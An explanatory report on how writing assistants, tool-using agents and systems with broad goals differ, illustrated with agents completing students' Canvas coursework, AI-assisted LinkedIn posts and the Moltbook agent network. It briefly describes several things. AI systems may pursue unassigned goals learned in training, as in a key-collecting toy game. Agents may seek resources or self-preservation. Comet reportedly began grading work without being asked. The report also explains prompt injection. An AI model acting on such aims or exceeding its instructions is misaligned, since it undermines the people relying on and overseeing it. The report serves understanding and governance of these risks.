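# Everyday AI for writing and business, and the prospect of agents with broad goals

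## What separates a writing assistant, an agent and a system with broad goals

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to input. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude let people use a language model through a chat window to draft an essay, shorten an email or write up a report. Used this way, the model is an assistant that answers one request at a time and leaves the person to act on the result. Companies now also sell the same models as agents, which use software tools over many steps to reach a goal and check the results as they go. For example, an agent can write a post, publish it, read the replies and write another.

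Some researchers expect AI systems to go further and pursue broad goals over long periods, perhaps including goals that nobody gave them. Writing assistants, agents and systems with broad goals differ in several ways: how long they work alone, what they can access, how broad their goals are and who set those goals. A system can rank high on one of these and low on the rest, so better technology doesn't simply move every system along a single scale from assistant to agent to broad goals.

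### How a model answers a prompt

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, produces a reply, and the steps are much the same in an ordinary chat. The product's software first assembles a prompt, which contains the person's message and usually instructions from the company that the person never sees. It then converts the prompt into tokens, small units of text that are often parts of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model uses these to produce new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text, which is why replies appear on the screen a few letters at a time.

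Codex sends the model the whole conversation with each new message, so the prompt keeps growing. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version and continues.

A writing assistant acts only within the conversation. If a marketing manager asks for a post about a product launch, the assistant writes it, and the manager decides whether to share it.

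### The same model in a loop

To build an agent, a developer adds tools and a loop. A tool is a function that software can run, such as a web search, a file editor or an email program. The developer describes the available tools in the prompt, and the model can then answer with a tool call, a piece of text that names one tool and supplies its inputs. The surrounding program carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In outline:

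```
record = instructions + list of tools + request
steps = 0

while steps < limit:
    output = model(record)
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run(output)
        record = record + output + result
        steps = steps + 1
    else:
        show output to the user
        stop
```

Without tools, this is a writing assistant, because the model's first output goes straight to the user. Engineers call the stretch between a person's message and the point where the system stops a turn. With tools, a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Bolin points out that the closing message may be the least important product of a turn, since the main output is often the files the agent has changed.

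The loop normally ends when the model writes a message instead of another tool call. That message may report success, or it may be a question. Developers often add a cap on the number of steps as well, a practice that Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes as a way to keep control. (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models.)

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim through the company's system, which flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude has no record of the cap, so it asks permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Once it has permission, it reads the policy, revises its plan and continues. Claude chose the next step from what it had just observed, without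 a programmer having written a rule for that situation.

Anthropic describes four components that shape how such an agent behaves: the model, the tools, the environment in which the agent runs and the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. A harness might forbid the agent to file any claim without the employee's confirmation. The tools determine what the agent can affect. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into three groups by their direct effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it and action tools change something outside the system. A model can draft a letter or recommend a share without action tools, but it needs them to send the letter or buy the share.

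### Conflicting definitions of "agent"

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires models to direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording would cover a program that follows a fixed script, if it works unattended. Anthropic calls that a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model picks the steps.

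Older definitions of an agent differ even more. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook counts anything that senses its environment and acts on it as an agent, which would include a thermostat. In 1997, Franklin and Graesser required an autonomous agent to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", which would exclude a receipt-filing program because its agenda belongs to an employee. Business people often use the word to mean a replacement for a member of staff.

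The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from readers. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal matters because it implies when the loop should stop. He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in some products one model already assigns work to another.

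Here, "agent" is used in an engineering sense to mean an AI system that uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal, checking results as it goes. The definition doesn't specify where the goal came from, as Franklin and Graesser's does, because that should be settled by evidence rather than by definition.

### Levels of autonomy

Two agents with the same loop and the same tools can still need very different amounts of user involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's remaining role. To illustrate the levels, the paper uses the same model, tools and computer at each one, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

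| Level and user's role | What happens to the request | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code. | Runs the whole job and calls on the agent when needed |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan. The user edits it, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
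| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking which literature to pursue and whether its references look sound. | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a yes to the report's format. | Approves or refuses when the agent is stuck or the action is consequential |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with figures and analysis. | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

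Feng and colleagues conclude from this that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very able agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on simple, well-defined work. Claude's users, for example, can let it read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation, and changing that setting changes the agent's autonomy without changing the model. Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 provide some further evidence. The longest turns in its programming agent lengthened smoothly across model releases, but if capability alone had driven the change, each release should have brought a jump. Anthropic's guesses at the cause include growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements, though the data do not show how much each contributed.

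Autonomy is not entirely independent of capability, however. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose two scales for use inside ExxonMobil, one for what an agent can do and another for what the company allows it to do. An agent's capability sets the maximum level, and the company chooses a level at or below it, much as a firm may require a fully competent employee to get a signature. They rate one of the company's own data-engineering agents as highly capable but deliberately hold it at a lower level of permission. They criticize Feng's scheme for offering no procedure for assessing capability or for weighing the consequences of a given level. Feng's proposed test for autonomy is also meant to keep autonomy separate from capability, but it rates an agent by the least help it needs to pass a set of tasks, which is at least partly a measure of capability.

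An agent's nominal level can also overstate how closely people supervise it. Users get tired of approving requests, and a user who approves everything leaves the agent close to level 5 in practice. Feng and colleagues worry about this "rubber stamping". Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated permission requests, so its programming agent can instead show a complete plan for approval before it starts.

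### Broad goals

Autonomy concerns how much a person is involved, while the breadth of a goal concerns the range of situations it covers, how long it runs and how much freedom it leaves in the choice of means. Much of this follows *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), which describes "broadly-scoped goals" as applying to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. Freedom of means is listed separately because even a short-term, specific goal can leave many means available. For example, "Get five hundred people to the launch party on Friday" concerns one event in one week, but it permits invitations, discounts, nagging and lies.

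Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goals by complexity, from a single aim that an agent can pursue directly to one that it must break into many subgoals and balance against each other. A complex goal can still be narrow. Winning at Go is very complex, but the board and the rules limit what an agent can do. A goal such as "make us better known" is broad because it sets no limits on how an agent might pursue it.

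An agent's autonomy also doesn't determine how broad its goal is. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can use only a calculator and runs in the background all day, processing sums without supervision. It is highly autonomous, but its goal is narrow. A company could also give an agent a broad goal and require it to ask before every step.

Developers can narrow a goal by setting its limits in advance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company intends its models to behave, requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for work with real-world effects. The scope states which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. It always includes a time limit, after which work stops until someone confirms a new scope. In the document's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant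 proposes to spend no more than $4,000, use only the user's saved travel account and finish within 24 hours.

### Where a goal comes from

The most obvious source of a goal is a user's request, but goals can also come from standing instructions. A developer who builds a product on a model can write text that the model receives before every conversation, such as an instruction to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer. OpenAI ranks its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Text that the model finds on a web page has no authority by default.

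Requests are rarely complete, so the system also has to guess what the user means. A person who pastes in an error message without comment presumably wants an explanation. The *Model Spec* encourages such inference but forbids the assistant to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. The assistant may advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

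Training is the hardest source of goals to inspect. Developers usually train a model on text and then with feedback, adjusting the network towards outputs that earn high ratings. Ngo and colleagues argue that a model will tend to learn the goals most consistently associated with reward, which may not be the goals the developer intended. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French, a welcome case of a learned goal being broader than the training. A less welcome case comes from a toy game built by Langosco and other researchers, in which a program earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers made keys outnumber boxes, the program kept skilfully collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use.

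Nobody had asked for a key collection, so collecting keys is a small example of an independent aim. As the term is used here, an independent aim is one that a system pursues although no user, operator or developer gave it that aim. Such an aim need not be broad or harmful. An aim is not independent just because it comes from training, since instruction-following also comes from training and the developer wanted it.

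*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a standard distinction between instrumental goals, which serve some further end, and terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. An agent on an advertising job may ask for a larger budget on its own initiative, but only because the job requires it. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a coffee-fetching machine has a reason to keep itself running until the errand is done. An unrequested step is therefore weak evidence of an independent aim. Better evidence would be the same behaviour continuing after it had stopped helping with the assigned task.

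The *Model Spec* draws the line in the same place. Under the heading "No other objectives", it bars models from adopting goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power and money, and allows them to consider these things only as means to following instructions. The ban extends to OpenAI's own mission of benefiting humanity, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. These are statements of intent, and the 2025 *Model Spec* acknowledges that models in use do not yet fully meet it.

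Attackers sometimes hide instructions in an email or web page, hoping that an agent reading it will obey. This is called prompt injection. An agent that follows the hidden instructions pursues a goal its user never gave it, but the goal still belongs to a person, the attacker, so this kind of hijacking is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

### Five questions and a launch post

These distinctions yield five questions that one can put to any AI system at work:

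1. Who starts the work?
2. How long does it run before a person checks it?
3. What can it change?
4. How wide is its goal?
5. Where did the goal come from?

Suppose a small company is about to launch a product and has an AI system to help with publicity. Three requests of growing ambition, and a final case in which there is no request at all, get these answers:

| | Who starts it | How long unchecked | What it can change | How wide the goal is | Where the goal came from |
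|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a post about our launch" | A person, every time | One reply | Nothing outside the chat | One text | The request |
| "Run our account this month" | A person once, then the agent | Minutes to weeks, depending on settings | Posts, replies and messages on one account | One account for one month | The request, standing instructions and some guesswork |
| "Grow the company's influence" | A person once, then the agent | No natural end | Whatever its tools reach | Any situation, any period, most means | The request, with guesswork supplying most of the content |
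| A system that seeks influence unasked | The system | Until somebody notices | Whatever its tools reach | Possibly just as wide | Training, without anyone intending it |

Running the account is a case of delegation, in which the company hands over a whole task and leaves the choice of steps to the system. Almost every answer changes. The agent needs action tools, and to answer comments at midnight it must be an always-on agent, one that keeps running between conversations and can start work without a new request. How long it goes unchecked depends on the level of autonomy the company picks. If the manager were a consultant, the agent would circulate a calendar of planned posts for comment. As an approver, the manager would hear from it only before it bought an advertisement or replied to a journalist. As an observer, the manager would have only a log and an off-switch. The goal is broader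 than before, but it is still limited to one account and one month.

Giving an agent a broad goal such as "Grow the company's influence" affects its loop, even if its tools, permissions and level of autonomy stay the same. The agent can observe that the month is over, but nothing it observes would show that the company has enough influence, so any stopping point has to come from outside, through a deadline or a spending cap. The agent also has more means to choose from. It could post more often, buy followers, court local politicians or run down a competitor. The request rules out none of these, so the agent has to guess what the company would accept. It may well also set about acquiring money and contacts, because they are useful for almost anything it might try next, and it would still be working for the company in doing so.

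A system that seeks influence unasked differs from the other two in where its goal comes from. Researchers disagree about whether longer-running agents and wider assignments make such unassigned goals more likely. The system might behave just like an agent told to grow the company's influence, with the same posts and budget requests, and the difference might show only if the company withdrew the instruction and the behaviour continued. A model that only drafts text could also have a goal of its own and tilt every draft slightly towards it, even if a person published each one.

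## Student essays: from drafting help to agents that take the course

Student coursework allows a direct comparison between assistants and agents, because either can produce the same essay. Surveys show fairly well how students use chatbots. There is less evidence about agents, and most of it comes from individual tests, news reports and teachers' accounts.

### What students ask an assistant to do

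*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports an annual poll for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. The polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025 and weighted the answers by characteristics such as gender, year of study and type of institution. The margin of error is about three percentage points. Kortext, a company that sells AI study software, sponsored the survey.

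94% of the students had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half in 2024. The most common uses were for understanding and planning rather than writing. 61% had asked for an explanation of a concept, 49% for a summary of an article, 40% for research ideas and 39% for help structuring their thoughts. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it. Only 12% had put AI text directly into assessed work, but that share had risen from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

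The 12% includes anyone who said they had ever done this, from a student who once pasted in a paragraph to one who pastes in every essay. It may be an underestimate, since students may not want to admit to something their university could treat as misconduct. The rise from 8% is only slightly larger than the margin of error, though the increase over two years is clearer.

In most of these uses, the student still decides what the essay argues and writes it. A student who edits generated text leaves much of the writing to the AI but still chooses what to keep. One who pastes in AI text unchanged may have decided almost nothing about the content, but still has to read the assignment, ask for the text and hand it in. The survey's definition of generative AI covers tools that produce content "in response to prompts", and none of the answer options described software that submits the work itself.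 The figures therefore cover assistants and don't measure how many students use agents.

### Agents that log in to the course

Many universities run their courses through a learning management system, a website where teachers post readings and assignments and students submit their work. Canvas is one of the most widely used. In late 2025 several companies offered agents that could use such a site as a student does. Some were agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent that reads the page, clicks, types and then reads the next page. Programming agents use the same loop, but work with a file system instead of a website.

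In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, the English teacher Anna Mills describes trying Perplexity's Comet, an AI agent that the company had just made free for students. Mills gave it a Canvas account that contained no student data, and it started on the quizzes immediately. According to the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, another educator, Tim Mousel, showed that such a tool can log in, find the assignments due and complete them. Teachers in California's community colleges report the same in their own courses, where agents complete work for students that includes quizzes, discussions and assignments, according to California Virtual Campus's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025).

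By August 2026 The New York Times was reporting that some American students hand over entire online courses to AI. The blogger rawveg recounts in *Six Words and a Login* that the newspaper's reporters tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly, the tools students use most, and that none refused to write a whole paper. An instruction as short as "Log in and complete my quiz" was enough to get an agentic browser to do it. These accounts don't include a count of the students involved.

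The quality of AI's work is less of an obstacle than it was. In the HEPI poll, only 42% of students thought AI content would get a good grade in their subject, and 25% of arts and humanities students thought so. Eight months later, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded that AI can complete almost all written assignments set for its undergraduates, as Spitalniak (2026) reports in *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*.

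### Einstein: the claims and the evidence

The best-known product of this kind, Einstein, lasted only a few days. A startup called Companion launched the agent in February 2026 and marketed it to students as a replacement for doing coursework. On its website, which Landymore quotes in *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas*, the company promised that Einstein "logs into Canvas every day, watches lectures, reads essays, writes papers", joins discussions and submits homework automatically. It also told students to "Set him up and forget about it". Landymore doubted the claims, noting that the work might be shoddy and that people behind the scenes might be doing some of it.

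For *Is Schoolwork Optional Now?* (2026), a reporter for The Atlantic tested Einstein on a free, self-paced course in introductory statistics. Einstein worked through all eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour. It took one quiz 15 times, but it finished with a perfect score, and the reporter had barely read the course website. This is good evidence that the product worked on quizzes but weak evidence for the advertisement's other claims, because a self-paced statistics course doesn't test whether an agent can write a passable history paper, contribute to a seminar discussion or keep going for a whole term.

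Einstein was also less original than its website suggested. According to the education blogger Stephen Downes, the educator Michelle Kassorla tried it and found within minutes that it was a thin layer over OpenClaw, an existing open-source agent. The website had promised Einstein came with its own virtual computer, but Kassorla found she had installed an agent on her son's machine, potentially exposing everything on it.

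Einstein's marketing changed almost at once. The newsletter The Cheat Sheet, in *(424) LMS Killer Einstein Rebrands, In Hours, Then Dies*, compared saved copies of the website from the morning and afternoon of Tuesday 24 February. The morning version advertised that Einstein submitted homework. The afternoon version promoted it as a "personal tutor" that guided students step by step. The newsletter doubted that anyone had changed the software in those few hours. By Thursday the site was gone.

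Legal demands seem to have ended Einstein AI, partly because of its name. Advait Paliwal, the company's 22-year-old founder, said that CMG Worldwide, which licenses Albert Einstein's name for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had demanded he stop, according to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026). He also reported a letter from Instructure, which owns Canvas, according to an Inside Higher Ed extract in the UCLA Faculty Association's *straws in wind part 272* (2026). Paliwal then began promoting Companion's more general agent to students. Others have since entered the market, including a new app that completes and submits college homework, which The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) covered in November 2026.

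### One essay, two ways

Suppose a history student has to write 1,500 words on why Britain repealed the Corn Laws and upload them to Canvas by midnight on Friday.

A student using an assistant opens Canvas, reads the question and asks the assistant to explain the background. The student then asks for two possible outlines, picks one, and either writes the essay or edits a draft written by the assistant. The student also uploads the file, so if they stop partway through, no essay is submitted.

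With a browser agent, the student types "do everything that's due this week" and leaves. The agent then works through roughly these steps:

1. It opens Canvas in the student's account and reads the list of deadlines.
2. It finds the essay, then opens the question and the set readings.
3. The model drafts the essay from what the agent has read.
4. The agent uploads the file and presses the submit button.
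5. It reads the confirmation page and moves on to the next item, or reports that it has finished.

A developer could make the agent stop before step 4 and show the student the essay. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this would change the student from an observer to an approver.

| | Assistant | Browser agent | Einstein, as advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The student, with every message | The student, once per batch of work | The student once, then the agent whenever a new assignment appears |
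| How long does it run unchecked? | One reply | Until the batch is finished | Potentially a whole term |
| What can it change? | Nothing outside the chat | Submissions, quiz answers and discussion posts in the student's name | The same, and possibly other services that share the login |
| How wide is the goal? | Part of one essay | The work due this week | The work set in the student's courses |
| Where did the goal come from? | The student | The student, with details from the teacher | The student, with details from the teacher |

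The answers to the first three questions differ greatly between the columns. The student goes from directing every step to directing none, and Einstein, as advertised, would have been an always-on agent. The goal broadens much less. Unlike "grow the company's influence", even the broadest version is a list of tasks that someone else has written, each with a deadline and usually a mark.

The goal also remains the student's, although the student may know very little about it. Mills points out that someone who tells an agent to do the homework might never find out what the homework was. All the detail then comes from the teacher, but the agent is still working because the student wants the homework done.

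The Atlantic's reporter never asked Einstein to take a quiz 15 times, but retaking it served the assigned goal of completing the course, so the persistence is not a sign of an independent aim. The University of Missouri System's guidance mentions a stranger case, a report that Comet logged in to Canvas and began grading work and writing feedback without being asked. If the report is accurate, the agent went beyond its instructions. But teachers use their accounts for grading, so a bad guess about what the user wanted would explain the behavior at least as well as an aim of the agent's own. The report is also second-hand and has too little detail to settle the matter.

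An agent can get access to much more than its task requires. Damien Williams, who teaches philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina, told Times Higher Education that students' course logins also open their email registration and financial aid portals. He called giving those logins to an unknown company "extremely dangerous". An agent doesn't need a financial aid account to finish an essay, but a mistake, a data breach or a hidden instruction from an attacker could still affect that account.

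### The colleges' concerns and the developer's defence

Teachers worry first about learning. Many online quizzes exist to give students practice, and McMaster University warns in *agentic ai* that students who delegate them lose that practice while appearing successful. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment that gives this some support. Researchers had medical students work through virtual patient cases with or without an AI diagnostic tool, and with or without feedback. Those who had both AI support and human feedback did best, while those who used the AI alone scored lowest and were the most confident. The tool only assisted students, who still read the cases, so a student who hands a whole course to an agent gets even less practice.

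Colleges also fear for the value of online degrees. In autumn 2024, about 27% of American students in higher education studied entirely online, according to figures that rawveg cites. If employers stop trusting those courses, honest students lose too. Mills told 404 Media, for *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, that the damage would fall on people who work full time or raise families and can't come to a classroom.

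Paliwal defended Einstein by telling 404 Media that horses became freer once cars replaced them, and that students could likewise stop doing work that machines can do. He told Landymore that students already used ChatGPT and paid homework services, and that education would adapt to AI as it had to calculators. He told The Atlantic that he had released Einstein to alert educators to what AI could already do.

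Teachers set essays so that students will learn from writing them, not because anyone needs the essays. The horse comparison doesn't fit, because a carriage only has to reach its destination, no matter what pulls it. The calculator comparison is better because schools did change what they tested, although a calculator doesn't take the exam in the student's name.

His claim to have been sounding an alarm is harder to judge. Marc Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, thinks Paliwal was trying to make quick money and made up the nobler motive afterwards, because someone who meant to provoke people would hardly rebrand the product as a tutor within hours. But Paliwal has said he asked an AI for a website "that people would get angry over". Whatever his motive, he was right about what agents could do. Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor at the University of Virginia and a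 critic of Einstein, agreed with part of his diagnosis. He told 404 Media that universities had taught students to treat a degree as a transaction, and that software could now complete it for them.

Critics disagree about who should act. Mills wants AI companies to tell their agents not to complete work in student accounts, or at least to label the agents so that course websites can block them. Perplexity told the Times that making agents identify themselves would endanger students' privacy and security. When a user asked Instructure to block agents from logging in for students, the company marked the request "Will not consider", but California's colleges have continued to press it for safeguards.

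Some teachers have already changed their courses. *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes a software engineering course with 100 to 170 students in which agents could do every assignment. Kästner kept nearly all the learning goals but now tests understanding through exams, video demonstrations and conversations with teaching assistants instead of homework. He admits that some of the changes go against the evidence on good teaching. Princeton has ended its century-old tradition of unsupervised exams after an AI cheating scandal, according to IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. Supervised work is much harder to arrange for students who never come to campus, and in 2023, 57% of the courses offered by California's community colleges were fully online.

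## Social media: AI-written posts and accounts run by agents

Unlike an essay, a social media post gets public reactions, comments and votes within hours. People use AI to help write posts, and some now leave the posting to agents. The best evidence on AI-assisted writing of posts comes from LinkedIn, a professional network. Much of the evidence on agents comes from Moltbook, a network built for them.

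### AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, collected 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 authors between June 2025 and February 2026. They had no record of who had used AI, so they ran every post through EditLens, a language model that estimates how heavily AI has edited a text.

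EditLens estimates the probability that a post belongs to each of four classes, numbered from 0 (human-written) to 3 (AI-generated). The AI score is the average class number, weighted by those probabilities and divided by three, so it runs from 0 to 1. For example, a post with a 20% chance of being in class 1, 50% in class 2 and 30% in class 3 scores (0.2 + 1.0 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.7.

An EditLens score of 0.7 doesn't mean that AI wrote 70% of the words, and human writing rarely scores zero. LinkedIn posts from 2012 to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 0.39, while the recent posts averaged 0.50. EditLens put 6.6% of the old posts in its highest class, almost certainly by mistake. The score is therefore more useful for comparing large groups of posts than for judging a single one.

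Well-known authors get more reactions whatever they write, so the main analysis compares each post with other posts by the same author. It covers 559,149 posts by the 106,968 authors who had at least two posts. A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's average received 1.5% more reactions and comments combined. The median post in the full sample had 76 reactions and comments, so for a typical post the difference is about one extra reaction or comment.

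Wu and colleagues then checked whether ordinary features of the posts could explain this difference:

| Feature | In a post scoring 0.1 higher | Engagement with such posts | Share of the association explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0% more words | 24% higher when a post is twice as long | 59.9% |
| Links | 11.9% less likely to contain one | 17% lower with a link | 34.0% |
| Requests for engagement | More likely to ask for comments, shares or follows, less likely to end with a question | About 23% higher with a request to comment | 4.8% |
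| Formatting and sentiment | More bullet points and emoji, slightly less positive | Lower with bullet points, higher with positive wording | −6.3% |

Together these features account for 92.4% of the association. Once the model controls for them, an author's posts get about the same engagement regardless of AI score, although a small association with comments remains.

### Why this doesn't prove that AI causes engagement

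Comparing posts by the same author controls for lasting differences between people, but not for differences between one person's posts. Suppose someone writes a quick remark about the weather, then asks an AI assistant to polish a post announcing a new job. Colleagues comment on the announcement to send congratulations. It would have both a higher AI score and more comments than the weather post, even if the polishing made no difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe their results as correlational.

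The detector could also produce part of the association. Posts from before ChatGPT already varied in score, so some of the variation must come from style, and a careful post written without AI might score higher than a hasty one by the same person. The result also depends on comparing posts by the same author. Across all authors, the association between AI score and engagement is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, depending on the model's control variables.

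The study also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post, while those whose score fell by at least that much got 6.4% less. This is consistent with AI helping, but someone who starts looking for clients might both use more AI and try harder in other ways. Authors who increased their AI use also posted 10.7% more often, but those who cut back posted 4.5% more often too, so AI probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

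*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models rewrote 99 LinkedIn posts from before 2020, following requests based on real ChatGPT conversations. The rewritten posts were generally longer, so using AI can lengthen posts. The experiment doesn't show that the extra length causes more engagement.

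In a separate test, 214 regular LinkedIn users rated original and AI-refined posts without being told which were which. Refinement had no detectable effect on how trustworthy they found a post, and they identified AI involvement correctly only 49% of the time, close to chance. People say in surveys that they dislike low-quality AI content, but readers can't penalise AI help they don't notice. Similarly, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) found that AI-generated text on Reddit between 2022 and 2024 got about as much engagement as human text.

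### How much of the web contains AI text

Beyond LinkedIn, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages in an August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in snapshots going back to January 2019. The share was near zero before 2022 and has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

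They couldn't simply count the pages that a detector flagged, because detectors both flag human text and miss AI text. With a single detector, the relationship is:

```
share flagged = (AI share × detection rate)
              + (human share × false-alarm rate)
```

To measure false alarms, they used pages archived before 2022, when very little AI text was online, and counted every flag as a mistake. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. To measure misses, they used text of known origin, and the detector caught about 72% of the fully AI-generated English text. If it flagged 26% of a group of English pages, the true share of AI-generated pages would be (26 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 32%. The full model combines two detectors and lets their error rates differ by language, page length and type of site.

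The estimate is less reliable for other languages. The main detector caught only 36% of the labelled AI text that wasn't in English, so the correction has to be much larger. That detector comes from the same EditLens release as the one in the LinkedIn study, so the two studies may miss some of the same kinds of AI text.

AI text is also spread unevenly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as small businesses and personal pages. The figures count pages rather than visits, so they don't show how much of what people read is AI text. They also don't show whether a person or an unattended program started the work, since even a hairdresser who asks a chatbot to tidy up one paragraph can add to the total.

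### Moltbook, a network for agents

Only agents could join Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, so there was supposed to be no doubt about who was posting. Like Reddit, it has communities organised by topic where members post, comment and vote. The agents run on OpenClaw, the open-source software that Einstein was built on. OpenClaw wakes each agent at intervals, often of four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. In March 2026 Meta agreed to buy the network, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

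*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the largest dataset, with nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected by 6 October 2026. They came from 184,909 agents that had each posted or commented at least once. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 shortly after launch and later fell by more than 90%. Fewer than 1% of posts attracted large numbers of repetitive spam comments, but those posts held about half of all the comments collected, and the researchers excluded them from their analysis.

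The remaining activity looked much like a human network in some ways. A few posts and communities attracted most of the attention, and new comments on a post declined at about the rate that earlier researchers had found on Twitter. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of particular communities.

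On Reddit, a discussion with twice as many comments gets about twice as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about 73% more. De Marzo and colleagues tested several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, but none accounted for the difference. Larger discussions on Moltbook also had more direct replies to the original post but few long exchanges.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found even less sign of relationships. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be a thin imitation of human online behaviour, without the sustained exchange that makes conversation social.

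De Marzo and colleagues attribute the similarities largely to agents following the majority and favouring content that is already popular. Programs can do both without wanting company or status, so the similarities don't show that agents have human motives.

### Who was behind the striking posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and declare hostility to humanity. It was never clear how much of this came from agents.

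In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reported that the site's database was open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners. The site didn't check that posters were AIs, so a person could post as an agent with a simple web request. At least one well-known post was apparently written by a person. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had shared the post, which called for private spaces where people couldn't observe the agents. Business Today (2026) reported that MIT Technology Review later found the writer was a person pretending to be a bot.

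Li looked for human involvement more systematically by studying the timing of posts over the site's first two weeks. An agent that acts only when its software wakes it should post at fairly regular intervals, but one prompted by a person may post at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average, and counted a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% showed signs of autonomy and 54.8% showed signs of human influence.

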